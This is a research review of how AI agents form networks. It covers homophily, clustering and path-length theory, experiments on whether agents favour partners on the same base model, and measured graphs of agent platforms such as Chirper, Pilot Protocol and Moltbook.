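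Above 2*m*, the number of steps is proportional to distance, as on a grid without long links, so path length among *N* agents with *m* traits grows as *N*^(1/*m*). When Biskup wrote, this proportionality had been proved only in special cases, including Benjamini and Berger's result for one dimension. *All spatial random graphs with weak long-range effects have chemical distance comparable* (2024) states it for long-range percolation generally and proves that path length grows at least in proportion to distance in a broad class of other spatial networks. Benjamini and Berger conjectured that at exactly 2*m*, path length grows as a smaller power of size, and that this power depends on how dense the long links are.

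The lower threshold, α = *m*, concerns clustering and comes from keeping the mean degree fixed. The number of agents at distance *x* from a given agent grows as *x*^(*m* − 1), while the chance of a link to each falls as *x*^(−α). If α is greater than *m*, the agent's expected number of links approaches a finite limit as the network grows. If α is less than *m*, the expected number keeps growing, in proportion to *N*^(1 − α/*m*). As Boguña and colleagues explain, the mean degree can then stay constant only if every link probability is scaled down, including those of the closest pairs, which makes clustering disappear.

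For example, with one trait and α = 0.5, if the network grows from 10,000 agents to a million, the expected number of links per agent would rise tenfold, so every link probability has to fall tenfold to offset this. An agent's partners are also typically a hundred times further apart, which makes a link between them another ten times less likely. Clustering therefore falls a hundredfold, in line with Kosmidis and colleagues' simulations, in which it declined in proportion to 1/*N* below the threshold.

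For α below *m*, path length grows with the logarithm of network size if the mean degree is fixed. Biskup cites a result that any two nodes in this range are at most *m*/(*m* − α) steps apart, rounded up, which is two steps in the example. That result applies to networks where the number of links per node grows without limit, so it does not describe sparse networks.

### Thresholds at realistic sizes

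Whether similarity alone produces a small world in the middle range, as is often said, depends on the definition. It does under the one Boguña and colleagues use, which requires path length to grow more slowly than any power of network size, but not under the stricter one, which requires logarithmic growth. The difference can be large. The next table shows how many times longer paths become when a one-trait network grows from 1,000 agents to a million, first using the exponent in Biskup's theorem and then using a formula that Kosmidis and colleagues fitted to their simulations.

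| α | Biskup's theorem | Fit to simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.8 | 96 | 6.9 |

Logarithmic growth would double the path length, and growth in proportion to size would multiply it by 1,000. The columns differ because the theorem describes the limit of ever larger distances, while the simulated networks had around 100,000 nodes. Similarly, the fitted power of the logarithm in Boguña and colleagues' simulations levels off as α approaches 2*m*, whereas Biskup's exponent grows without bound. At the likely sizes of agent networks, the thresholds probably look more like gradual changes than sharp boundaries.

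More traits blur them further. Above 2*m*, a million agents with one trait have path lengths that grow in proportion to 1,000,000. With four traits, the figure is 1,000,000^(1/4), or about 32, and with eight it is under 6. Newman points out that grids with many dimensions could explain short paths in real networks without any shortcuts, provided each node has many more links than there are dimensions. However, if agents link only when they are close on all traits combined, many traits also mean few triangles, as Dall and Christensen's formula shows.

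Talaga and Nowak's simulations used α = 2, 4 and 8 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 traits, and none of those combinations falls strictly between the thresholds *m* and 2*m*. With one trait, even α = 2 is already at the upper threshold. With sixteen traits, α = 8 is well below the lower one, so paths should be short but clustering should eventually fade. Their networks with many traits did lose clustering as they grew. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about the one range in which similarity alone might produce both clusters and fairly short paths.

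Applying these results to AI agents is an inference. The theorems assume that nodes are evenly spaced and that pairs link independently, and an investigator would need to know how many traits matter and how link probability falls with distance along them. Even a preference that looks mild may be too strong to produce short paths. With one trait and α = 3, doubling the distance between two agents cuts the chance of a link to about an eighth at long distances, and path lengths already grow in proportion to the number of agents.

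### Where agents might get their shortcuts

Random contacts are the simplest way short paths could arise. A platform might send a request to whichever agent is free, or a purchasing agent might ask a few random suppliers for quotes to check that its usual ones are competitive. On the ring, one random link in a hundred was enough. But the contacts have to be random with respect to the traits that matter. If the platform picks at random from agents that one vendor sold to one industry, most of the links it creates will still be short.

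Agents with several roles could create shortcuts without choosing partners at random. Suppose an agent finds half of its partners by industry and the other half by negotiating style, and the two traits are unrelated. A partner from the same industry could have any style, so each link joins agents that are close on one trait but usually far apart on the other. Path length should then grow only with the logarithm of the network's size, even though all linked agents have something in common. Clustering falls, as in the earlier two-trait example, where linking on separate traits gave 0.19 instead of 0.587. The shortcuts disappear if the traits are correlated, for instance because companies in one industry all buy the same agent.

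Hubs are the most powerful source of short paths. Boguña and colleagues studied networks in which the chance of a link depends on the two nodes' expected degrees as well as their distance, so hubs can link to more distant nodes. The degrees follow a power law, with the share of nodes of degree *k* falling as *k*^(−γ). If γ is between 2 and 3, a few hubs are so large that path length grows more slowly than any power of the logarithm of network size, however sharply link probability falls with distance. Mean local clustering, the measure they used, persists as long as α is above *m*. If γ is above 3, the hubs are too small to change the thresholds, but they can slow the growth of path length so much that a modest-sized network looks like a small world.

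Homophily is unlikely to create hubs of that size. Talaga and Nowak found no statistical evidence of a power-law tail in 4,732 of their 4,800 networks, and very little in the other 68. Among AI agents, large hubs would more likely come from design, such as a coordinating agent or a message board that everyone can read and write to. The single coordinator added to the ring brings any two agents within two steps of each other. It also raises mean local clustering from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowers global clustering to 0.08, as in the earlier example with two coordinators, where the two measures also diverged.

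Base models fit the theory less well than graded traits do, because two agents either share a base model or do not. Suppose 1,000 agents were split equally among four base models, and each agent had ten links to randomly chosen agents on its own base model. Homophily would be complete, but clustering would be only about 0.04. The average path within a group would be between two and three steps, and no path would connect one group to another. Rerouting 1 per cent of the links at random would create about 37 links between groups, enough to connect the whole network with short paths. It would not create tight clusters, because agents would have to sort themselves by something finer than the base model, such as industry or vendor, for those to form.

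A network needs so few shortcuts to have short paths that incomplete records can easily miss them. An investigator who drew 100 links at random from the ring with 1 per cent of its links rerouted would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no shortcuts, and could conclude that messages need about 50 steps to cross the network when they actually need about nine.

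## Would agents built on the same models or data form such clusters?

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome leads every forecaster to make an error in the same direction. But the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so the models seem to differ much less than people do.

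Models also made similar mistakes on the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Unrelated test-takers can also pick the same wrong option because it is tempting, so the 87 per cent partly reflects the wording of the questions.

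Comparing many pairs of models on the same questions helps to separate the two effects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often agree when both are wrong, but that some pairs agree far more than others. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 per cent of the time, although the paper identifies no announced connection between them. Agreement was higher between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Models have become much more accurate since these tests, so current ones may agree even more often when wrong.

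Models that make the same mistakes can still write very differently. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network whose agents used five base models from five companies. They trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. It identified the right base model for 92 per cent of texts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Phrases like "audit trail" were common in text from OpenAI's gpt-oss, while "resonates deeply" was common in text from GLM-4.

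How similar two agents are therefore depends on what one measures. Agents on different base models would look similar when compared by their test answers but would form five separate clusters when compared by writing style. A purchasing agent that judged suppliers by the style of their messages could end up sorting them by base model, but one that judged them by their forecasts would find little difference between them.

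### What two agents can have in common

Agents built on the same base model often make the same choice even when they have many options. Besides the case in which 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, Anthropic describes a writing workshop in which several agents, in several separate runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. In another trial, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) likewise finds that levels of cooperation vary less among simulated agents than among human participants.

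Agents that act alike can still fail to cooperate. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

The agents in these trials had almost everything in common, so the results cannot show which shared feature made them act alike. Deployed agents can share some features and differ in others:

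- **Base model.** This has a strong effect on style. Roytburg and Ippolito gave each agent a persona and rotated the personas among the models. When they averaged the text for each combination of model and persona, the closest match was the same model with a different persona 92 per cent of the time.
- **Training data.** Companies train on overlapping collections of text, which could explain why their models make the same mistakes. The error correlations do not prove it, because training one model on another's outputs could have the same effect.
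- **Instructions.** A classifier could also identify the persona, out of 43, for 33 per cent of texts, compared with 2 per cent by chance. Instructions therefore leave a clear mark, though a weaker one than the base model.
- **Context.** Two agents with different histories and documents have different information to act on, but Anthropic still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.
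- **Owner.** A common owner need not make two agents write or reason alike. It does tend to give them related tasks and a channel to each other.

These features also divide a population into groups of very different sizes, and group size strongly affects clustering. Hundreds of thousands of agents might run on a popular base model, while one company's purchasing department might run two dozen.

### A shared base model is a label, not a distance

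Two agents either share a base model or do not, so base models divide agents into groups whose members are all equally similar in this respect. Knowing that two of an agent's partners run on the same model as 200,000 others barely helps predict whether those two partners are linked to each other. Distance on a graded trait is more selective because it confines most of an agent's partners to a small neighbourhood.

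Jackson (2008), in *Average Distance, Diameter, and Clustering in Social Networks with Homophily*, worked out what happens when links depend on labels of this kind, which he calls types. Each node has a type and an expected degree. Two nodes with expected degrees *d*₁ and *d*₂ are linked with probability

*h* × *d*₁ × *d*₂ / *D*

where *D* is the sum of everyone's expected degrees and *h* is a multiplier that depends on the two types. If *h* is one for every pair of types, the types make no difference. Under homophily, *h* is higher for two nodes of the same type than for nodes of different types. The multipliers also have to balance so that every node keeps its expected degree, which means that extra links within a type replace links to other types.

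Jackson proved that homophily leaves the average distance in a large network unchanged, at about log(number of nodes) / log(typical degree), under three main conditions:

1. Every multiplier stays above some fixed positive number, so each type keeps some links to every other type.
2. The typical degree grows a little faster than the logarithm of the network's size, but more slowly than any power of it.
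3. No node has a degree far above the typical one, and almost all nodes have enough links outside their own type to keep the network connected.

The proof starts by deleting links at random until every pair of nodes has the smallest multiplier, say 0.2. This leaves an ordinary random network with a fifth as many links as the full network without homophily, and its average distance is log(number of nodes) / log(0.2 × typical degree). As the degree grows, the factor of 0.2 matters less to the logarithm, so this distance approaches that of the full network without homophily. Restoring the deleted links can only shorten paths. Paths also cannot be much shorter than this, because a node with a limited number of links can reach only so many others in a few steps.

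In a sparse random network, mean local clustering fades as the network grows. With similarity-based links, it stays above zero if each node has at least a fixed share of its links within its own type and the types are not much larger than a node's degree. The group of agents on a popular base model is far too large to meet the size condition unless each agent has links to a sizeable share of the others.

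Two cases, each with a million agents and 20 links per agent, show how much this matters. The first is a larger version of the earlier 1,000-agent example. A fifth of the agents run on each of five base models, and each agent links only to random agents on its own model. Each group has 200,000 members, so two partners of the same agent are linked with probability 20 / 199,999, and clustering is about 0.0001. An agent's 20 partners make 190 pairs, and only about one agent in fifty would have any linked pair among its partners. Clustering is only five times the level expected by chance, which is the highest multiplier the balancing rule allows for random linking within five equal groups.

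In the second case, the agents sit in groups of 25 that share an owner or a task. Each agent has links to 16 of the 24 others in its group, so any two members are linked with probability two thirds. It also has links to four random agents elsewhere. An agent's 20 partners form 190 pairs. Of these, 120 are within the group, and two thirds of those, or 80, are linked. Almost none of the other 70 pairs are linked, so clustering is about 80/190, or 0.42. The multiplier is about 33,000 within a group and 0.2 between groups.

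The second network also has short paths. Counting how many agents a message reaches at each step gives an average of about six steps, compared with about five if all of each agent's 20 links were random. Under Jackson's theorem, the two figures converge only as degrees grow, and a gap remains at 20 links. The theorem does not cover the first network, whose base models have no links between them.

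Other combinations of group size and links within the group show which of the two matters more:

| Group size | Links within the group, out of 20 | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 200,000 | 16 | 0.00005 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 0.0001 |

In all these cases, clustering is roughly the cube of the share of links that stay within the group, multiplied by the number of links per agent and divided by the group size. The share is cubed because all three links of a triangle have to stay within the group. Making groups ten times larger cuts clustering about tenfold, and halving the share of links within them cuts it about eightfold.

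A widely shared base model does not create tight clusters by itself, but a more specific similarity, such as a common owner or task, can. An agent that starts copies of itself to split up a job would create a small group of this kind.

The two kinds of similarity are easy to confuse in data. Suppose that in the second case each owner runs all 25 of its agents on one of the five base models, chosen at random. All 16 of an agent's links within its group then go to agents on the same model, and so do about one in five of its other links. This makes 84 per cent of all links same-model links, compared with 20 per cent under random linking. The network would look strongly homophilous by base model even though no agent had considered base models when forming links. If every owner mixed models at random instead, the share would drop to 20 per cent, but clustering would still be 0.42.

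Short paths also do not guarantee that groups influence each other quickly. Jackson cites his work with Benjamin Golub, which shows that homophily can slow learning across a network by orders of magnitude without changing distances. In the second case, a message would cross the network in a few steps if every agent forwarded it, but an agent that weighed all its partners' views equally would take four fifths of its input from its own group.

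### Do agents prefer partners with similar profiles?

Besides the groups created by outside factors, agents might form finer groups themselves by seeking out partners like them. Experiments that ask language models to choose contacts often find that the models choose similar ones.

In one experiment in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, 50 agents each received a random hobby, favourite colour and location, and could form up to five links. Agents linked to others with matching attributes more often than they would by chance, and a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby. A shared lucky number mattered much less.

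The same paper also tested choices in real human networks. The researchers removed one of a person's contacts, then asked a model playing that person to choose a new one from a list that included the removed contact. The list had 15 candidates in three Facebook networks from American universities, and five in a phone network from Andorra and a company network. They then fitted a formula in which the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to

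(degree)^*a* × (similarity)^*b* × (shared contacts)^*c*

Similarity is based on the number of profile attributes in common, such as a graduation year or type of accommodation. If *b* is 2, a candidate with twice the similarity score of another is four times as likely to be chosen, other things equal. If *b* is negative, the model favours candidates who differ from the person it is playing. The fitted values of *b* for three of the networks were:

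| Model | Caltech Facebook | Andorra phone calls | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.21 | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 2.13 | 3.47 | −0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 1.95 | 3.45 | −1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 1.94 | −2.44 |
| Llama 3 70b | 2.43 | 3.92 | −0.36 |

The other two Facebook networks gave values between 0.47 and 2.57, but the GPT-4o Mini results are identical in both, probably because of a copying error. The sign changes in the company network because the profiles there distinguish managers from subordinates, and agents playing subordinates sought out managers. The models therefore do not favor similarity in every setting. They seem to reproduce what people would do in each one, which may not help much in predicting how a purchasing agent chooses a supplier.

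Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew whole networks in this way. They started with four linked agents and added newcomers one at a time until each network had 350. Each newcomer was shown 50 existing members, along with each member's number of links and one attribute, such as political orientation or age group, and chose three to link to. Across the study, four models made more than a million decisions.

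Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found very strong homophily, which they measured with attribute assortativity. This measure is 0 for random linking and 1 when every link joins agents with the same attribute. It exceeded 0.95 for political orientation, which with two groups of equal size means more than 97 per cent of links stayed within a group. Homophily was weakest for gender and education.

Yet clustering was highest when newcomers saw no attributes. Nearly all of them then chose the members with the most links, so two partners of a newcomer were likely to be hubs that were linked to each other. Showing an attribute drew some choices away from the hubs. It added few triangles, as Jackson's analysis would suggest, because a label with two values splits 350 agents into groups of about 175. With an average of six links per agent, random linking within groups of that size would give clustering of only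 about 0.03.

Degree assortativity was also negative for every model and attribute. By Talaga and Nowak's rule of thumb, this would rule out homophily as the main process behind these networks, even though nearly every link in the political ones connects similar members. The rule is misleading here because newcomers sought out popular members as well as similar ones, which created hubs. Hubs also made the rule misleading when coordinators joined the ring.

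In both studies, "similar" meant having the same profile attributes. A single base model made all the choices in each network, so neither study could test whether agents favour partners built on their own model. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents on Chirper, a social network for AI agents, were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts, but it measured similarity by the content of posts, not by the underlying model.

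Preference for similar profiles can disappear when agents choose someone to work with. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, gave an agent a task and six candidate partners with different personalities, and told it that the candidates were otherwise identical. One candidate always had the same personality as the agent. Agents picked that candidate in 25 of 225 trials (11.1 per cent), compared with the 16.7 per cent expected by chance.

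However, some personalities were far more popular than others, so random choice is not the best comparison. Agents with no assigned personality chose the conscientious candidate in 69 per cent of trials and never chose the extraverted or agreeable one. If an agent's own personality had no effect on its choice, agents would have picked their own type about 20 per cent of the time. The observed rate is well below that, but most of the gap comes from conscientious agents, which chose their own type in only 29 per cent of trials, compared with 69 per cent for agents with no personality. They usually explained that they wanted a partner who would spot risks or supply ideas. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so this experiment tests the effect of personality and does not test the effect of base models either.

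### Do agents prefer partners on their own base model?

Roytburg and Ippolito used a simulated social network to test directly whether agents built on the same model form clusters. In each run, 20 to 40 agents on two, three or four base models wrote posts and commented on each other's. The agents did not know which model anyone ran on. The researchers rotated the personas so that a popular persona could not make one model look popular. For each pair of models, they compared the number of comments with the number expected if agents had commented at random.

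Agents on gpt-oss commented on each other's posts 44 per cent more than expected. Homophily explains little of this, because the other models' agents also commented on gpt-oss agents' posts more than expected, by just under 40 per cent on average. Agents on Magistral, a model from Mistral, commented on each other's posts 15 per cent less than expected, and the other models' agents commented on those posts 21 per cent less than expected on average. In both cases, agents favoured their own model's posts by only five or six percentage points relative to how other agents treated them, so a model's overall popularity mattered far more than whether it was the agents' own.

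The attraction came from the text, since the base model added almost nothing to predictions of how many comments a post would receive once the researchers accounted for writing style and length. The effect also grew with the variety of models. In runs with four base models, agents running gpt-oss received 93 per cent more comments from other models' agents than expected. If agents chose partners in the same way, links would concentrate on agents running the most attractive model, making them hubs. Agents on less popular models would link outside their own group, so the network would not divide by base model. However, commenting on a post is a much smaller commitment than choosing a supplier, and all five models were small.

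The results are very different when agents can see labels. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into two games with a shared goal. The agents had to elect a leader in one game and agree on whom to remove in the other. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The researchers identified groups of agents that adopted each other's votes and compared them with the model families, using a score that is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly.

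When agents saw no model names, the score was between 0.02 and 0.08, so sharing a base model did not bring them together. When they saw everyone's true model family, it rose to between 0.24 and 0.76. When the names were shuffled, so that agents believed false information about themselves and others, the groups followed the false names, with scores between 0.18 and 0.69, and mostly did not match the true families. Agents also split into groups when colours replaced the names. The models' writing styles differed detectably, but this did not produce groups without a label.

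Because of the splits, groups that could see labels took 30 per cent more rounds on average to decide, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. The agents probably split because every candidate for leader was equally good, which made a shared label the obvious Schelling point. But they also split, though less sharply than in the removal game, when they had to answer difficult science questions and elect a leader whose answer would count for the group. The study measured whose votes agents adopted, which is related to, but not the same as, whom they would choose as a partner.

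Other experiments also suggest that labels matter more than the models behind them. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave in to a mistaken majority 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 16.4 per cent when its members belonged to their own model family. The difference was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. The effect was the same size when the majority came from an arbitrary group to which the researchers had assigned the model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) adds that models tend to rate another model's reasoning as highly similar to their own, so without labels they may be poor at recognising which agents are like them.

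Agents can also learn to ignore a label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) finds that a group label alone produces 6 to 9 points of favouritism. When agents had first watched their group treat everyone equally, favouritism fell to about zero, and when the group had favoured outsiders, they favoured outsiders too. This held for all fifteen models. An agent's preference for its own label depends partly on what it has seen other agents do, which a designer can influence.

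A directory that displays each agent's base model could therefore create a preference for partners with the same model, and Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding such labels from the agents. But the groups in their games had only two to nine members, so a preference for one's own label could produce tight clusters. In a market of a million agents, a preference for one's own base model would leave each agent with hundreds of thousands of equally attractive partners, and clustering would stay close to zero. Labels shared by only a few dozen agents, such as the name of an owner or a small vendor, are much more likely to create clusters.

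## What do measured networks of AI agents look like?

Researchers have mapped the links on at least three networks of AI agents: Chirper and Moltbook, which are social networks, and Pilot Protocol, a messaging network on which two agents must accept each other before they can talk. The studies do not test whether agents on the same base model are linked more often than chance would predict. On Moltbook, which most of the studies cover, a few hubs account for so much of the structure that homophily is hard to detect.

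### Chirper and Pilot Protocol

Each AI agent on Chirper starts with a short character description and then decides for itself when to post, reply or follow another agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* covers 32,000 of these agents and 7 million posts, from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers turned each agent's posts into a list of 384 numbers and compared the lists. On average, agents were 1.91 times as similar to those they followed as to those they did not. This shows homophily, but it does not measure how much similarity raises the chance of a link. The paper describes agents as 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents, but its appendix defines the figure as a ratio of average similarities.

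Homophily was weak on the traits the paper tested. Attribute assortativity, which is 0 when links are random, was 0.13 for political leaning, compared with 0.58 in a human network. It was 0.064 for whether an agent had ever posted something toxic, compared with 0.125 and 0.15 in two human networks. In earlier experiments where agents chose partners from a list of labelled profiles, values for political orientation were above 0.95, so agents on a live platform may sort themselves far less.

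A small-world network has short paths and much higher clustering than a random network. The average path between two Chirper agents is 3.00 steps, compared with 2.95 in a random network with the same degrees. If only mutual follows count as links, the figures are 3.44 and 3.22. The paper concludes that Chirper is not clearly a small world because its paths are about as short as random ones, but a small world should have short paths. The paper did not compare Chirper's clustering with that of a random network. It plots clustering by degree, without an overall figure, and describes the values as lower than Facebook's and similar to Twitter's. The 23,616 agents with mutual follows have about 19 such links each, so clustering in a purely random network with the same number of agents and links would be only 0.0008. Chirper's clustering could easily be higher than that, so it may still be a small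 world.

Pilot Protocol is closer to the channels that purchasing agents would use. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026), written by the protocol's creator, analysed a snapshot from 11 February 2026 with 626 agents and 1,567 links. Messages are encrypted, so the data show who accepted whom but not what they discussed. The global clustering coefficient was 0.384, and the mean local coefficient was 0.373.

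Calin compares these figures with 0.008 for a random network. Applying Newman and Park's correction for uneven degrees to Calin's count of connected triples raises the figure expected by chance to about 0.02, which still leaves most of the clustering unexplained. Calin does not report a path length. The 34 per cent of agents outside the largest connected group cannot reach most of the network.

The clusters seem to be related to when agents joined. Pilot Protocol assigns addresses in order of registration, and Calin noticed many links between agents with neighbouring addresses. Agents might prefer others that joined when they did, or one owner might have set up a batch of agents with the same script. Two details fit the second explanation. About 64 per cent of agents had a link to themselves, which Calin thinks could come from scripts that work through a list of peers, and three of the ten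 best-connected agents have consecutive addresses. Under that explanation, the clusters would be a result of induced homophily. Agents can also list their skills, but Calin did not test whether agents with similar skills were more likely to be linked.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and reply to comments. The platform does not publish a full list of who follows whom, so researchers have had to infer links from other activity, and their methods differ.

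Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, linked each agent to the agents whose posts or comments it replied to. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, applied the same rule to a larger snapshot. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also used both comments and replies to identify the most central agents. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, counted only comments directly on a post, and built a second network by linking agents that had posted in the same submolt. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, linked each commenter to the agent that wrote the post.

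*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) treats all agents active in a thread within the same hour as one group. *MoltGraph* (2026) draws the network in three ways, based on coordination between agents, on posts and on submolts. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller sample of 5,839 comments. The average degree and density it reports imply a network of about 380 agents.

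In the table below, "chance" means random networks designed to preserve each agent's degree, and a dash means the study gives no figure.

| Study | Data from (2026) | What counts as a link | Agents | Clustering | Path length | Reciprocity | Degree assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | Comment or reply | 5,981 | 0.043 global, 0.470 mean local | 2.91 | 0.197 | −0.21 |
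| Hou and Ji | 2 February | Comment or reply | 17,417 | Above chance | — | Low | Negative, below chance |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Comment on a post | 14,067 | — | — | 0.01 | — |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Posting in the same submolt | 10,191 | — | — | Does not apply | — |
| Sodano and colleagues | Not stated | Comment on a post | 39,924 | — | — | — | — |
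| Lu and colleagues | January–March | Same thread within an hour | 23,840 | Below chance | — | Does not apply | — |
| *MoltGraph* | 30 days | Three versions | 11,874 | 0.39–0.49 global, 0.61–0.75 mean local | — | — | — |
| Ting and colleagues | Not stated | Comments | About 380 | 0.109 mean local | 3.44 | — | — |

Reciprocity, the share of links that run in both directions, depends heavily on how a link is defined. Suppose agent A comments on B's post and B replies to the comment. Under Holtz's rule, this exchange creates a link each way. Under the rule of Price and colleagues, B's reply does not count, so the link runs both ways only if B also comments on one of A's posts. Their data also include at most 100 comments per post. These differences probably explain much of the gap between Holtz's figure of 0.197 and their 0.01. Both are below the 0.3 to 0.7 that Holtz cites for some human social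 networks.

### Why the clustering figures differ so much

In Holtz's Moltbook network, the mean local clustering figure is eleven times the global one. The global measure mostly reflects hubs, because a hub with 1,000 partners has 499,500 pairs of partners, while the mean local measure mostly reflects agents with few partners. On Moltbook, then, an ordinary agent's partners are often linked to each other, but a hub's rarely are. The two measures are nearly equal on Pilot Protocol because no agent there has more than 39 links.

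The definition of a link has an equally large effect. Suppose ten agents take part in a thread. If each commenter is linked only to the author, the thread adds nine links and no triangles. If every participant is linked to every other, it adds 45 links and 120 triangles.

The submolt network of Price and colleagues is extremely dense. It has about 32 million links, or 62 per cent of all possible pairs, so clustering would be about 0.6 even if the links were random. Nearly all the links come from one large submolt called "general", where 8,000 agents posting once each would be enough to create 32 million links. When Price and colleagues left out every submolt with more than 100 members, only 804 agents and 3,368 links remained, and the agents were divided into 99 communities.

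Incomplete data can also lower clustering. A triangle appears in a sample only if the sample contains all three of its links. A random tenth of the links would contain about one in a hundred of the connected triples but only one in a thousand of the triangles, so global clustering would fall tenfold. Ting and colleagues had about a twentieth as many comments as Holtz, and the data of Price and colleagues are missing links from the busiest threads because of the limit of 100 comments per post. The range from 0.043 to 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of whether Moltbook became more or less clustered over time.

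### Hubs or homophily?

Degree assortativity is a rough test of whether homophily formed a network. In Talaga and Nowak's simulations, linking by similarity gave values around zero or above, whereas Holtz found −0.21 on Moltbook. Very uneven degrees can also produce a negative value on their own, because a hub with thousands of links has few other hubs to link to, so most of its partners must have few links.

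Hou and Ji checked for this by comparing the network with randomly rewired versions of it. Rewiring repeatedly picks two links at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with links from A to D and from C to B. Each agent still sends and receives the same number of links, but who is linked to whom becomes random. Assortativity was more negative in the real network than in the rewired ones. By Talaga and Nowak's rule, homophily cannot be the main process that formed Moltbook's network. The hubs could still be masking some homophily, since adding coordinators to a network based on similarity also makes assortativity negative.

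A few agents are hubs, with far more links than the rest. The median agent in Holtz's data replied to only one other agent, while the average was 11.7. In the data of Price and colleagues, the busiest commenter had commented on posts by 3,473 agents, and the most popular author had received comments from 423. No agent ranked in the top twenty both as a commenter and as an author. When Sodano and colleagues removed the 1 per cent of agents that had commented on the most others, the largest connected group shrank to 75 per cent of the network, compared with 99 per cent when they removed 1 per cent at random. Moltbook thus depends more on prolific commenters than on popular authors to stay connected.

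Hubs of either kind can produce short paths and triangles even if no agent favors similar agents. Suppose ten agents write popular posts and all comment on each other's. Another 1,000 agents comment on these posts. Half of them comment on posts by one of the ten authors and half on posts by two, chosen at random. Any two agents are at most three steps apart, and about 2.8 on average, because each is linked to a popular author and the popular authors are linked to each other. Every agent that commented on two authors' posts also forms a triangle with those authors.

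In this example, mean local clustering is about 0.50 and global clustering is about 0.015. Holtz reports a similar pattern for Moltbook, with a path length of 2.91, mean local clustering of 0.470 and global clustering of 0.043. But degree assortativity in the example is about −0.94, far below Moltbook's −0.21, so many of Moltbook's links do not fit such a simple arrangement. Even so, the short paths and high mean local clustering are not evidence of homophily, because popular posts can produce both.

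Prolific commenters have the same effect. An agent that comments on every new post is linked to every agent that posted, and any comment between two of those agents completes a triangle. Much of Moltbook's early activity looks like this. Holtz found that the median wait for a post's first comment was 24 seconds and that 34 per cent of messages were exact copies of others. Seven texts made up 16 per cent of all messages. An account that pastes the same text under the newest post is not choosing partners for their similarity.

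Hou and Ji's main comparison suggests that there are more triangles, or fully linked trios of agents, than the hubs can explain, because clustering was well above its level in the rewired networks. However, when they counted the different patterns of links among three agents, they found fewer triangles than in rewired networks. The two results are hard to reconcile, since rewiring hardly changes the number of connected triples, so higher clustering should mean more triangles. The pattern counts came from a random sample of 5,000 agents, and a sample that happened to miss a few hubs would have too few links of every kind. The clustering result is probably more reliable because it uses the whole network.

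Lu and colleagues found less closure than chance would produce, using a stricter measure that requires three agents to have appeared together in a group. They compared the network with 1,000 random versions that were supposed to preserve the number of threads each agent joined and the size of each thread. Yet the paper reports that inequality in degree and average thread size were far from their values in the random versions, which is impossible if the randomisation kept them fixed. The result is therefore weak evidence against extra triangles.

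Any extra triangles in Moltbook's network may have formed because agents were online at the same time. Price and colleagues found that the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes, and that more than half of all posts appeared during the same six hours of the day. Agents that are active at the same time see the same posts and comment on them, whether or not the agents are alike.

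Some groups of similar agents do exist. In the submolt network, Price and colleagues found 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano in the same few communities, and nearly every pair was linked. Several had names like XNO_Advocate_Bot (XNO is Nano's trading symbol). The names suggest an organised campaign, so the agents may have been similar and linked because someone set them up that way.

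### What a sound test needs

To find out whether similar agents seek each other out, a study would need a comparison network with the same degrees, a record of each agent's base model, data on when links formed, and a way to detect human steering. Existing studies have some of these, but none has all four.

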